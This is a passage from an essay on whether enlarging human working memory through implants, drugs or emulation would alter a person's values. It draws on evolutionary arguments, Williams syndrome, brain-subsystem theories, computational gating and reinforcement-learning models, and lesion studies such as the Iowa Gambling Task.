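The second is that selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, whereas people also want things that don't, which is why they invented contraception. Suppose a woman with a larger working memory plans her life more carefully and decides to have one child instead of three. She passes on fewer copies of her genes, but she has lost nothing she wanted.

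This answer can also justify changes that are not modular. Bostrom and Sandberg consider a drug that makes people more compassionate. The body could easily have evolved to make a similar substance, so extra compassion probably reduced people's chances of surviving and reproducing, perhaps by leading them to spare enemies who later came back. We might want the drug anyway. It passes the test even though its whole purpose is to change what people care about, because the test is only whether a change is likely to be worth having.

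The third is that evolution could not reach the improvement, or has not reached it yet. Evolution can't make silicon chips. It can also get stuck where every small change makes things worse. For example, a smaller appendix may be more prone to infection than a larger one, so selection may be unable to eliminate the organ by gradually shrinking it. Even where it can make progress, evolution is slow. If a variant raises fitness by a fraction *s*, the ratio of its copies to other copies of the gene grows by a factor of about 1 + *s* each generation. To spread from one in 10,000 copies to half of them, it needs about ln(9,999)/*s*, or 9.2/*s*, generations. With an advantage of 0.1%, this takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years at 25 years per generation.

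Bostrom and Sandberg warn against concluding that a memory chip escapes Algernon's law just because no animal could grow one. If evolution could have produced the same effect by other means, we still need to know why it didn't. Evolution could have selected for a larger working memory built from ordinary neurons, so the chip's designers still have to explain why about four items were enough.

### What a larger working memory might cost

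Several theories explain why working memory is so small. *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems* argues that the limit helps us learn. When people meet something wholly new, they can't know how its parts fit together, so they have to try arrangements more or less at random. Three items can be put in 6 orders, four in 24, and seven in 5,040. A small working memory keeps the search manageable and prevents large, untested changes to long-term memory.

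Interference between items may also set the limit. *Cognitive Reserve?* describes the neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav's proposal that the brain restricts how much it handles at once to avoid cross-talk, in which tasks that use the same representations disrupt each other. The brain could give each task its own representations, but it needs shared ones to apply a lesson from one situation to another.

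Timing is a third candidate. During memory tasks the brain shows a slow electrical rhythm, theta, and a faster one, gamma. Half a theta wave lasts roughly 100 milliseconds, long enough for about seven gamma waves. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* proposes that the cortex replays one item per gamma wave, so each takes about 14 milliseconds, and that new input cuts off anything after the seventh. Nine items would need about 130 milliseconds, and according to the theory, lengthening the half-wave has its own drawbacks.

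A larger store might also make people too persistent. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that much of thinking consists of deciding when to drop one goal and take up another. In their example, working on a goal for *t* seconds yields 1 − e<sup>−0.6*t*</sup>, and switching takes 5 seconds, so the average yield per second is

(1 − e<sup>−0.6*t*</sup>) / (*t* + 5).

This is highest, at about 0.104, when the person switches after 2.9 seconds, and falls to 0.067 if she stays for 10 seconds. A person whose improved memory made her hold on to each goal too long would do worse by her own standards. Her friends might mistake her slowness to switch goals for greater devotion to them.

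These drawbacks all affect thinking, and they could fully explain why selection did not favor an enhancement. Suppose a larger working memory would have given our ancestors 2% more descendants, but its energy needs would have reduced their descendants by 1.5% and slower decisions by another 1%. Selection would then have kept working memory small even if enlarging it had no effect on anyone's values. An enhancement can also pass the law's evolutionary test and still change someone's goals. If a larger memory also made people care more about music and less about gossip, and this made no difference to how many children they raised, selection would not have prevented the change.

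One animal experiment comes closer to linking memory with values. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) discusses "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories but which were also more sensitive to pain. The engineered gene increases one component of a receptor that helps strengthen connections between neurons, and the forebrain uses this receptor in both learning and responding to pain. Later tests found that the mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly to lasting inflammation. How much a mouse minds an injury is something close to a value. Because the change came from a receptor involved in both memory and pain, the result is a better guide to the effects of drugs and gene edits, which act wherever their target is found, than to those of a device that affects a few selected circuits.

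Bostrom and colleagues advise caution when nobody can think of a plausible reason why an improvement would have reduced fitness, because the reason may be a subtle deterioration that is hard to detect. There are many plausible reasons why better working memory would have reduced fitness, which is somewhat reassuring, though it would help to know which of them is correct.

### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome might be a natural example of altered brain proportions changing what people want. Yudkowsky took the case from *The Symbolic Species* (1997) by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who thought that the large human frontal cortex matters mainly because it affects which signals dominate the rest of the brain. In Williams syndrome, the back of the cortex is unusually small, while the frontal lobes are closer to normal size. On Deacon's account, frontal signals therefore dominate more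 often and direct the child's attention to people and talk. If Deacon is right, surgically enlarging a healthy person's frontal lobes might also make frontal signals dominate more often.

Genetic research has since produced a rival explanation. People with Williams syndrome are missing one copy of about 26 to 28 genes on chromosome 7. One of these, GTF2I, helps control the activity of other genes. In 2012 Carolyn Mervis and colleagues compared children who had the syndrome with children who had an extra copy of the same stretch of chromosome. About 30% of the children aged 4 to 12 with the extra copy had separation anxiety disorder, compared with fewer than 5% of those with Williams syndrome. Mouse pups with additional copies of GTF2I were also more distressed when separated from their mothers.

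In 2019 Boaz Barak and colleagues deleted the mouse version of GTF2I only from excitatory neurons in the forebrain. The mice became unusually sociable and had thinner insulation than normal around their nerve fibres. A drug that promotes insulation brought their social behaviour closer to normal. This suggests that losing the gene affects sociability partly by changing how well signals travel between neurons, regardless of the relative sizes of the brain's lobes.

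Brain size may still contribute. In a 2004 brain-scan study, Allan Reiss and colleagues found that parts of the frontal cortex and the amygdala (a structure involved in fear and other emotions) took up a larger share of the brain in 43 people with Williams syndrome than in 40 comparison subjects. But people with the syndrome are also missing genes, so it can't show what a change in proportions would do by itself. Deacon's starting point is also disputed. Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues reported in 2002 that the frontal cortex takes up a similar share of the cortex in humans and other great apes.

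The language evidence has weakened as well. Children with the syndrome usually start talking late, whereas Yudkowsky described them as often speaking early, with complex sentences and large vocabularies. Jon Brock's 2007 review found that they are relatively good at understanding single words, but found little evidence that their grammar is better than their non-verbal ability would predict. They may therefore have no unusual verbal gift that dominant frontal signals could explain.

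The sociability is real, but it's hard to say whether it reflects different values. Many people with the syndrome are very anxious about things other than people, such as loud noises. In a 2005 imaging study by Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues, the amygdalas of participants with the syndrome responded less than usual to threatening faces and more than usual to threatening scenes. A child who runs up to strangers may want company more than other children do, which would be a difference in values, or may not see the danger in a hostile face, which would be a difference in ability. Since people with the syndrome have an average IQ of around 60, we also can't learn much from it about what happens when intelligence rises.

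### The case for separable parts

In his 2009 argument, Yudkowsky assumed that each part of the brain depends closely on the exact state of the others. Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, had given a reason in 1962 to expect looser connections. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Each time they add a part, there is a 1% chance that they are interrupted and whatever they are holding falls to pieces. The first has to add all 1,000 parts in one go, so the chance of finishing an attempt is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. The second builds stable units of ten parts and then joins the units, and each unit has about a 90% chance of being completed. Simon thought that evolution, which is also often interrupted, would produce complex things much faster if they were built from stable units.

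He called the resulting systems nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods it affects them only through its overall state. For example, if someone lights a stove in one room of a building with well-insulated rooms, the temperature within that room evens out within minutes. The room next door takes many hours to warm up, and how it warms doesn't depend on exactly where the stove is.

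If working memory and valuation are related like this, enlarging working memory would not affect values at first but might eventually. Suppose, for illustration, that each day values move 0.1% of the remaining distance towards whatever would suit the enlarged memory. They would have moved 0.7% of the way after a week, 31% after a year and 97% after ten years, so a short trial would find no change. Simon's argument doesn't give the real rate or guarantee that the brain's natural units correspond to "working memory" and "values". The units could just as well be "sight" and "movement", each with some memory and some valuing.

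Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2009 essay raised the same sort of objection. One pointed out that kidney transplants work even though nothing in our evolutionary past prepared us for them, because evolution tends to build bodies out of modules. But the kidney is more modular than working memory. A surgeon has to connect an artery, a vein and the tube that carries urine. Working memory depends on cells in the frontal and parietal cortex and on loops through deeper structures, some of which help with both gating and learning from reward.

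Another commenter cited the biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who regards robustness as a basic property of living systems, and added that a robust system also resists deliberate changes. So if the brain kept its values steady by cancelling out disturbances, it might cancel out part of the added capacity too. Kitano has also argued that systems that become robust to common disturbances tend to become fragile to rare ones, which is close to Yudkowsky's view.

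A third commenter suggested avoiding the problem of balance by adding neurons everywhere in the same proportion. But larger brains need disproportionately more wiring. TsviBT notes that white matter, the long-distance wiring, takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain but about half of a human's. A brain in which every region grew by 20% would therefore still have different proportions, or slower communication between its parts.

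### Where values might be in the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem is mainly the cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath it that helps select actions. Byrnes thinks it starts life with almost no useful content and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, where genes specify innate reactions such as hunger and pain, as well as part of the basis of social feeling.

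In Byrnes's account, the steering subsystem can't interpret a thought about visiting a sick friend, so trained circuits in the learning subsystem translate it into simpler predictions, such as that the visit will involve crying or affection. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with the body's present state to rate the thought as good or bad. If the rating is good, the thought persists and may lead to action. Otherwise, another thought replaces it. When the visit happens, the steering subsystem's reactions correct the circuits that made the predictions.

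Experiments on hunger support part of this. When researchers switch on a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus of a well-fed mouse, the mouse starts eating greedily within minutes, without any training. Nobody has found a comparable group of neurons for wanting justice. Byrnes would say that such desires are learned and that social instincts provide the original motivation.

Beren Millidge, who has worked on neuroscience and machine learning, thinks most human values are located in the cortex. In his account, people learn concepts such as fairness or loyalty largely from language and culture, much as they learn other concepts. Reward then attaches positive or negative feelings to these concepts, and the feelings spread to other concepts that the brain represents as similar. Finally, people form habits of thinking that fit what they have come to value.

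Innate rewards still matter in this account, but Millidge thinks they give little guidance to someone who is fed, warm and safe. Such a person will decide how to spend the afternoon mostly from learned ideas about what people like her should do. The cortex also sends signals to the areas that produce reward, so it can partly train itself. This helps explain why a photograph of a snake doesn't frighten people the way a real one does. In Millidge's view, no part of the brain stores values that learning can't alter. TsviBT takes a similar position in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), writing that even values depend on understanding.

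Some hunger strikers have starved to death for a political cause, so an idea they learned from other people outweighed one of the strongest innate drives. On Millidge's account, this is an extreme case of how human values ordinarily work. Byrnes could reply that the cause motivated the strikers through innate drives towards loyalty and the respect of comrades. Both explanations fit, and they differ mainly over whether to call the cause itself a final value. By the definition used here, it is one if the strikers wanted it for its own sake, even if social instincts first led them to want it.

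### If only the cortex grew

Both accounts have implications for a person whose cortex grew while her hypothalamus and brainstem stayed the same, though neither was written to predict the results of brain enlargement.

| | Byrnes's two subsystems | Millidge's learned concepts |
|---|---|---|
| At first | Innate drives stay the same, but reactions to new kinds of thought may be unreliable | Existing values persist, but may apply differently where concepts have changed |
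| After years of learning | The same drives support different learned desires | Values may shift as concepts and habits change |
| If a device only stores and replays familiar thoughts | Little direct change, since existing circuits can already assess the thoughts | Little direct change, since the concepts stay the same |

In Byrnes's account, the weak point is the translation between the two subsystems. A person with a larger cortex might have thoughts that her existing circuits had never learned to assess. At first, she might feel nothing about a plan that would horrify her if she pictured the victims, just as people can be unmoved by a large number of deaths. The steering subsystem could correct this only when the plan led to something it reacts to, such as the sight of someone in pain.

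Millidge suggests that increasing intelligence could change a person's values by changing their concepts. Suppose a man values his neighbours' children at 10, and values other children in proportion to how closely his brain represents them as resembling his neighbours' children. If it represents foreign children as 90% similar, he values them at 9. A larger cortex might draw finer distinctions and lower the similarity to 50%, so that he would value them at 5. It might equally recognise a deeper resemblance and raise the similarity. In either case, his feelings about foreign children would change without any change in his innate rewards.

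The accounts differ less about working memory than about the cortex in general. Both support the 2026 forum post's view that its replay implant would cause less drift than an added artificial network, because the network could develop its own concepts. But Millidge gives one reason to expect different choices. He thinks planning is slow and difficult for the brain, and that more intelligent people tend to rely on it more. Someone who could keep a longer plan in mind might follow her stated principles more often and her habits less. She would seem different to her friends, though she might say she was finally acting on values she already had.

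Human evolution included a rough version of this enlargement. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the cortex accounts for much of the difference. Humans still want food, sex, status and the company of their families, as chimpanzees do, but some also devote their lives to mathematics or to strangers' rights. This fits both accounts, because the old drives survived and learning added much more to them. But the drives had millions of years to adjust while the cortex was growing, and an implant would not allow time for that.

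The mice without GTF2I are a reason not to rely too heavily on the anatomical boundary. Barak and colleagues deleted the gene from forebrain neurons, mostly in the cortex and hippocampus, and left it intact in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The mice still became more sociable. Thinner insulation is very different from a larger memory, but the experiment shows that a change can affect how strongly an animal seeks company without directly altering the steering subsystem. Lesion findings in people provide a closer test of the same boundary.

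The boundary matters differently for brain emulation because the structures below the cortex would be harder to copy, as TsviBT warned. Scientists also understand what neurons do in under a second much better than what they do over longer periods, and hunger, moods and attachments last for hours or years. If Byrnes's proportions are right, an emulation could copy 96% of the brain perfectly and still get the drives wrong. The copy might remember its childhood, reason as well as the original and sound like her in conversation, yet gradually stop caring about her children, and this would happen sooner if the emulation ran faster.

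## Computer models of working memory

A programmer can enlarge a model's working memory by changing one number, while keeping the reward and everything else the same. Any change in the model's choices must then come from the added capacity. Models can therefore show the effect of extra working memory alone, which surgery on a person could not do because it would also change other things in the brain.

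### Slots and shared resources

The slot and resource accounts of working memory predict different mistakes. In a common test, participants see several coloured bars at different angles. After a delay, they see one of the bars again in grey and pick its original colour from a colour wheel. On the slot account, someone with four slots who saw six bars has stored the tested bar two thirds of the time. She picks almost the exact colour if she stored it, and guesses otherwise. On the resource account, she always has some idea of the colour, but that idea gets less precise with each added bar.

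Suppose her typical error is 10 degrees on the wheel when she has one bar to remember. If she divides the same precision equally among six bars, her typical error rises to 10 × √6, or about 24 degrees. If her memory then grew by half, she would have six places and stop guessing on the slot account, while on the resource account her error would fall to 20 degrees.

The two accounts also predict different decisions. In the earlier choice between A and B, B was better by 6 points by the person's own values. If she has slots, she switches from A to B once she can hold four consequences in mind. If she has a shared pool, she already has all ten values in mind, each with some random error. With a typical error of 3 points per value, her estimate of the difference between the options is typically off by 3 × √10, or about 9.5 points, and she picks A about 26% of the time. A pool 50% larger would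 reduce this to about 22%. Although her values stay the same in both cases, her friends would notice a sudden reversal if she has slots and almost no change if she has a shared pool.

### A store, a gate and a teaching signal

Neither account explains how an item gets into memory, which matters because people's measured capacity depends largely on how well they keep distractions out. One family of models adds gating, the control of what enters, stays in and leaves working memory. Aneri Soni and Michael Frank describe a recent version in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*.

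Their model stores information in "stripes", clusters of neurons in the prefrontal cortex that can each hold something different. When a bar appears, every stripe briefly represents the bar's colour, then loses it unless that stripe's gate opens. The gates are in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum. For each stripe, "Go" neurons help open the gate and "NoGo" neurons help keep it closed. If the Go neurons are more active, the gate opens, and the stripe's neurons keep one another active after the bar has gone. Another set of gates controls which stripe's contents affect the response.

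The network starts with random connections, so at first it opens gates more or less at random. When it reports a colour, it receives more reward the closer its answer is to the correct colour. If the reward is larger than the network predicted, a burst of dopamine strengthens the Go connections that recently opened gates. If the reward is smaller, a dip in dopamine strengthens the NoGo connections. Recently active connections carry a temporary tag, so a reward can change them even if it arrives several steps after a gate opened.

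The store itself is neutral, since a stripe holds red as easily as green. But reward has trained the gate, so what the store contains depends on what was rewarded in the past. For example, a woman's gate might have learned to keep losses out because dwelling on them never led to anything pleasant. She has room for all five consequences of option A, but the two losses don't get in. The other three add up to 6, against 5 for option B, so she picks A. More places wouldn't change her choice, because her gate would still keep the losses out.

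Gating is also a problem for the proposed implant that would replay items from working memory when they became relevant, because something has to determine what is relevant. If the person's own gate does this, the implant extends a selection she was already making. If the designers train a separate gate to make her more productive at work, it may remind her of deadlines more often than of her children. Her final values would be the same at first, but her thoughts, and so her choices, would shift towards what the designers rewarded.

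### What happened when the network had more stores

Soni and Frank trained their networks on the coloured-bar task with two, three or four bars, shown one at a time. They ran at least 80 copies of each network from different random starting points, for 50,000 trials each.

Some of the networks could also chunk. An extra layer of neurons combined each new colour with the colours already in memory. If the new colour was close to a stored one, such as two shades of blue, their activity overlapped and the layer settled on a shade in between. If the colours were far apart, the layer represented the new one almost unchanged. One stripe received this layer's output, and the others received the exact colour. The network's gates could learn which stripe to use, so it didn't have to chunk.

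With two stripes and two bars, chunking made little difference and slightly reduced precision. With three or four bars, the chunking networks guessed less often than the others. Much of the improvement was in recalling the bars they hadn't merged. For instance, when two of three bars were similar shades of green, merging them left a stripe free for the third, red bar. As the number of bars grew, the gates also learned to use the chunking stripe more often, although the rule for earning reward was the same.

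The networks that couldn't chunk performed poorly when given too many bars. They often left a stripe empty even though they needed it. They inevitably failed on bars they hadn't stored, and each failure caused a dopamine dip that also weakened gate openings that had been useful. The networks were still rewarded for the same things, although an observer might have thought they had stopped caring about the task.

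Extra stripes didn't fully make up for the inability to chunk. With four bars and four stripes, the network that couldn't chunk had a stripe for every bar, but still did worse than a chunking network of the same size. Soni and Frank then gave it eight stripes and compared it with a chunking network that had two. The larger network guessed slightly less often, but its answers were less exact. It read out 2.5 stripes at once on average, compared with 1.1 for the two-stripe networks, so other colours mixed into its answers. When an answer was close enough to earn a reward, dopamine strengthened every gate opening that had led up to it, including the useless ones.

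Soni and Frank also give a formula for how often a network would succeed by opening gates at random. With *n* stripes and *N* bars, the first colour has to survive the arrival of the later ones, and then the network has to read out the right stripe. The probability is

((*n* − 1)/*n*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> × 1/*n*.

They describe the chance of random success as falling when the network has more stripes, but by their formula it rises until there are as many stripes as bars, then falls. With four bars, it is 6.3% for two stripes, 10.5% for four and 8.4% for eight.

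Performance also depended on the balance between dopamine bursts and dips. With two bars, networks did best when bursts and dips had about equal effects. With three or four, success was rarer, and networks did best when bursts had somewhat stronger effects than dips. If dips were much stronger than bursts, even the chunking networks left stripes empty. Soni and Frank suggest that altered dopamine might impair working memory in this way in Parkinson's disease, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and schizophrenia.

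They conclude that the limit on working memory is probably computational rather than anatomical. The prefrontal cortex has far more stripes than the three or four items people can hold, so people may be limited by how well they learn to use them. The simulations show that such a limit is possible, but not that it explains the human one. The networks had to learn the task from nothing, whereas people can do it almost immediately once someone explains it. Each network also had the same number of stripes throughout its training, so the simulations did not test the case of an adult with a new implant, who would have well-trained gates for her old places and untrained gates for the new ones.

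If Soni and Frank are right, enlarging the store alone would probably leave values unchanged but bring little benefit. Changing the gate, or the dopamine signal that trains it, would be more effective but harder to do without affecting values, because the brain also uses dopamine to learn what is worth pursuing. Drugs that alter dopamine in people raise the same difficulty.

### When memory removes the surprise

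Working memory also affects what people learn from rewards. The psychologist Anne Collins and her colleagues study this with a task in which people see a series of pictures and find out by trial and error which of three keys to press for each. Most people can remember the right keys for three pictures, but with six they have to rely more on reinforcement learning, a slower process in which the estimated value of an action rises whenever the result is better than expected.

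In *The Tortoise and the Hare* (Collins, 2018), 85 students learned sets of three and six pictures, seeing each picture about 13 times. After an unrelated task lasting about 11 minutes, they took an unannounced test on 54 of the pictures, without feedback. They had done better on the sets of three while learning, but on the test they did better on pictures from the sets of six. Collins's explanation is that when working memory already predicts the reward, the reward is less surprising, and surprise drives the slower learning process.

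In the model that fitted best, the surprise δ is

δ = *r* − [η*W* + (1 − η)*Q*],

where *r* is the reward, *W* is the reward that working memory predicts, *Q* is the value that slow learning has reached so far, and η is the weight on working memory. After each trial, *Q* increases by αδ, where α is the learning rate. Rac-Lubashevsky, Cremer and colleagues, in *Neural Index of Reinforcement Learning Predicts Improved Stimulus–Response Retention*, relate the weight to the size of the store:

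η = ρ × min(1, *K*/*n*),

where *K* is the number of pictures that working memory can hold, *n* is the number in the set, and ρ is how much the person relies on working memory in general.

Working memory might instead slow learning by competing with it, which would lower α without changing the surprise. Both versions fitted the students' choices equally well, but they imply different brain activity. Surprise should fade faster in small sets if memory supplies predictions, and more slowly if it competes. Collins and Frank, in *Within- and across-trial dynamics of human EEG reveal cooperative interplay*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 40 people doing the task. The signal of surprise faded faster in small sets, which supports the equation.

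### A small store and a large one

In a simple example, two people are learning a set of six pictures. One can hold two pictures in working memory and the other can hold all six. With ρ = 0.9, the weight on working memory is 0.3 for the first person and 0.9 for the second. α is 0.1, and *W* and *Q* both start at one third because one key in three is correct. For simplicity, both people press the right key every time, receive a reward of 1, and forget nothing, so *W* is 1 from the second trial on.

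| Rewarded trial | Surprise, small store | Surprise, large store | Learned value afterwards, small store | Learned value afterwards, large store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The learned values differ a good deal after ten trials. Suppose each person later chooses between the new action and an old favourite with a learned value of 0.6, and working memory no longer helps. Under the model's usual choice rule, the probability of choosing the new action is e<sup>β*Q*</sup> divided by the sum of that term and the corresponding term for the old favourite. If β is 10, the person with the small store picks the new action 71% of the time and the person with the large store picks it 19% of the time.

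So a larger store can change learned preferences even when it changes nothing else. But this isn't goal change as defined earlier, because the reward was worth 1 to both people and *Q* only estimates how much reward an action brings. The person with the large store forms that estimate more slowly, and with enough practice both people's estimates reach 1.

That agreement depends on perfect memory. If the prediction in working memory always fades to 0.8 before the next trial, the surprise disappears only when *Q* reaches 1.09 with the small store or 2.80 with the large one. Both values exceed the reward, which suggests the equation shouldn't be trusted far beyond the dozen or so trials it was built to describe.

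### What people preferred afterwards

In the 2018 surprise test, participants chose which key to press, not which picture they liked. *Interactions Among Working Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Effort in Value-Based Choice* (Collins, Albrecht and colleagues, 2017) came closer to measuring preferences. Some pictures earned 2 points for a correct response more often than others, and participants later had to pick the more rewarding of two pictures. Young adults were better at this when they had learned both pictures in large sets, as one would expect from the equation.

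Participants also tended to pick pictures from small sets over equally rewarding pictures from large ones. The equation implies the reverse, because learned values grow more slowly in small sets. Collins and colleagues suggest that people find it unpleasant to strain their working memory, and that this lowers the value of whatever they are learning at the time. With a larger working memory, more tasks would feel easy. Someone who had avoided chess only because she disliked the strain might take it up, and her friends might wrongly think her tastes had changed.

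Rac-Lubashevsky and colleagues found both effects again in 86 people. They also measured a brain signal of slow learning, which grew faster in larger sets. The signal predicted how well people later remembered which key to press, but not how well they picked the more rewarding picture. This suggests that the interaction between working memory and slow learning is more about remembering which action to take than about what people come to like.

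People with schizophrenia tend to have smaller working memories than other people. In an experiment by Collins and colleagues, people with schizophrenia performed worse when a set grew from two pictures to three, whereas the comparison group did equally well with either number. Afterwards, both groups were equally good at picking the more rewarding pictures. The illness and its treatment could have affected the result in other ways, but a smaller working memory evidently doesn't have to distort the values that people learn.

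Brain imaging results are less consistent. In *The neurocognitive role of working memory load*, 56 people learned when to press a button and when to hold back, sometimes while doing a memory task. The memory task slowed their learning and increased the signal of surprise in the striatum. It didn't increase their Pavlovian bias, the tendency to act when a reward is available and hold back when there is a threat. That bias is probably closer to an innate value than anything the participants learned in the scanner. A small preliminary study by Gaillard, Guillod and colleagues (2019), *Striatal responsiveness to reward under threat‐of‐shock and working memory load*, found that the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, responded less to reward under high memory load.

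### Habit in place of reward

Collins has since questioned whether the slow process learns about reward at all. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalyses seven datasets with 594 participants, focusing on their mistakes. Each picture has two wrong keys, and a person who learns from failure should avoid the one she has tried more often. Participants did this in small sets, but in four of the five datasets that included sets of six, they barely did it with six. Late in learning, participants in two of the datasets even tended to repeat their more frequent mistake in the larger sets.

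Models with a standard reward learner couldn't reproduce this pattern, even when the learner ignored failures completely, because working memory still steered them away from past mistakes. A model with a habit process did better. Whenever a person chooses an action, the strength *H* of the habit increases by

α(1 − *H*),

whether or not the action earned a reward, although the learning rate may be lower after a failure. By itself, this process performs no better than chance. But if working memory leads the person to choose well most of the time, good choices become habits, and the result looks as if she had learned from reward.

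Under the habit model, a larger store produces a stronger learned preference for the rewarded key, whereas in the earlier run it produced a weaker one. Suppose that, in ten attempts, a person with a small store presses the right key six times and the same wrong key four times, while a person with a large store presses the right key nine times and the wrong key once. If habits start at one third and α is 0.1 after both successes and failures, the person with the small store ends with habits of 0.65 for the right key and 0.56 for the wrong one, and the person with the large store ends with 0.74 and 0.40.

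Neither model explains all the results. The habit rule alone doesn't explain why students in 2018 remembered pictures from large sets better despite having made more mistakes on them. Collins notes that results from delayed tests, when working memory can't help, look like ordinary reward learning. A model with all three processes fitted the seven datasets less well than the one with only working memory and habit, but she doesn't rule it out, because rewards might matter more in other tasks.

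### What a model can establish

Models are useful for refuting claims about what must happen. In some simulations, extra stores didn't improve memory, and in some, a larger store changed learned preferences even though the rewards stayed the same. But a model can fit people's choices well without showing that human brains work the same way. Two versions of the reward learner fitted the 2018 data equally well, and only recordings of brain activity could distinguish between them.

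Researchers can also use models to infer different causes for similar performance. In *Model-Based Electroencephalography Phenotyping Uncovers Distinct Neurocomputational Mechanisms Underlying Learning Impairments Across Psychopathologies* (2025), Ging-Jehli, Rac-Lubashevsky and colleagues gave the picture task to 255 people and found that those with depression, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia all learned less well than comparison participants. With the help of brain recordings, they linked bipolar disorder to faster forgetting, depression to relying on working memory when slow learning would have worked better, and schizophrenia to weaker use of working memory. The same approach could help researchers tell whether an implant had changed a patient's working memory store, forgetting or learning from reward.

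None of these models can show whether a larger store would change a person's final values, because the programmer or the experimenter sets the reward. The store can affect how quickly the model learns to get the reward, but not what counts as a reward. People may be different, because in Millidge's account the cortex sends signals to the areas that produce reward, so what a person has in mind could affect what she finds rewarding. A modeller could add that connection and compare a small store with a large one. The result would depend on how strong the modeller made the connection, so someone would first have to measure its strength in people.

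## Patients with brain damage

Unlike a computer model, whose rewards a programmer chooses, a stroke patient has her own values. If the same brain tissue produced both thinking and wanting, an injury that impaired one would always impair the other. Researchers can check this by testing patients on both.

### Single and double dissociations

Neurologists call it a single dissociation when an injury impairs ability A but spares ability B. This is weak evidence that the two abilities depend on different things, because A may be harder. Suppose both draw on one general resource, and A needs 80% of a healthy person's supply while B needs 50%. An injury that leaves 60% will make the patient fail at A and succeed at B, even though nothing specific to A is damaged.

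In a double dissociation, another patient's injury has the opposite effect, impairing B and sparing A. A shortage of one general resource can't explain both patients, since anyone with enough of it for A would also have enough for B. So the two abilities must depend on at least some different parts of the brain, though they may share others.

In an ideal double dissociation for this question, some patients would have lost working memory but kept their final values, and others would have normal working memory but changed final values. The first group would matter more for judging whether an augmentation could be modular.

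### The Iowa Gambling Task

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, often keep their intelligence, language and memory but make bad decisions about their own lives. Antoine Bechara and his colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task to reproduce this problem in the laboratory. The player draws 100 cards from four decks, trying to win as much play money as possible. Every card wins some money, but some cards also lose money.

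| Deck | Win per card | Losing cards in every ten | Total loss in every ten | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players usually favour A and B at first, then move towards C and D as the losses mount. Patients with ventromedial damage keep going back to A and B.

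Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1998), in *Dissociation Of Working Memory from Decision Making within the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, gave this task and two tests of working memory to 21 healthy people, nine patients with ventromedial damage, and ten with damage to the upper and outer parts of the frontal lobes, including the dorsolateral cortex. In one of the memory tests, four cards appeared for two seconds, two face up and two face down. They then disappeared for up to a minute while the participant read meaningless sentences aloud, which made rehearsal difficult. When the cards came back, all face down, the participant had to pick the two that had been face up.

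Four of the nine ventromedial patients, whose injuries were further forward, gambled badly but had normal working memory. The other five, whose injuries extended further back, did badly on both tests. Patients with dorsolateral damage on the right side had poor working memory but gambled normally, and those with dorsolateral damage on the left did normally on both.

This is a double dissociation, but one side is stronger than the other. Decision-making can clearly fail while working memory is intact. The patients with right dorsolateral damage, however, scored at the low end of the normal range on the gambling task, so their poor memory may have affected their choices a little. Bechara's group concluded that poor working memory makes decisions worse, but that working memory doesn't depend on good decision-making. We would expect this if people use working memory as a tool for getting what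 they want.

Later studies have not always found even this much separation. *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Stocco, Fum and Napoli, 2009) cites two in which patients with dorsolateral damage did gamble badly. However, Gläscher and colleagues (2012) mapped which injuries went with which problems and found two separate prefrontal networks. Damage to one, which includes the dorsolateral cortex, impaired abilities such as stopping a response and switching between rules. Damage to the other, which includes the ventromedial cortex, impaired decisions about value. But they too used the gambling task, and it's not clear that the task measures values.

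### Why a patient might choose the bad decks

A patient who prefers decks A and B may just not mind losing. If she weights losses by *w* relative to gains, ten cards from A or B are worth 1,000 − 1,250*w* to her, and ten from C or D are worth 500 − 250*w*. These are equal when *w* is one half, so if she minded losses less than half as much as she enjoyed gains, she would be right to choose the "bad" decks.

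Bechara's group later tried a version in which the good decks brought large immediate losses but larger gains later. A person who cared little about losses should have liked these decks. The ventromedial patients avoided them, so indifference to losses probably doesn't explain their choices. They may choose whatever looks better at the moment, which would lead them to the bad decks in both versions.

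Patients with ventromedial damage may instead have trouble revising a first impression. Stocco and colleagues describe an experiment by Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah, who moved the losses in the original task to the first few cards. The patients then chose as well as anyone else. This suggests that they had been slow to relearn, which would also explain why they avoided good decks that looked bad at first. If so, their final values could be the same as before the injury.

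Slow relearning can't be the whole explanation. In a 1997 experiment, three of six ventromedial patients worked out which decks were bad and kept choosing them. Healthy players begin to sweat slightly before they take a card from a risky deck. The patients didn't, although they did react after winning or losing. This fits Byrnes's account of the brain quite well. On that account, the innate reactions to a loss still occur, but the cortex no longer predicts them, so the thought of a risky card doesn't feel bad. Whether this counts as goal change depends on whether a person who hates losing, but feels nothing at the prospect of it, still has the same values.

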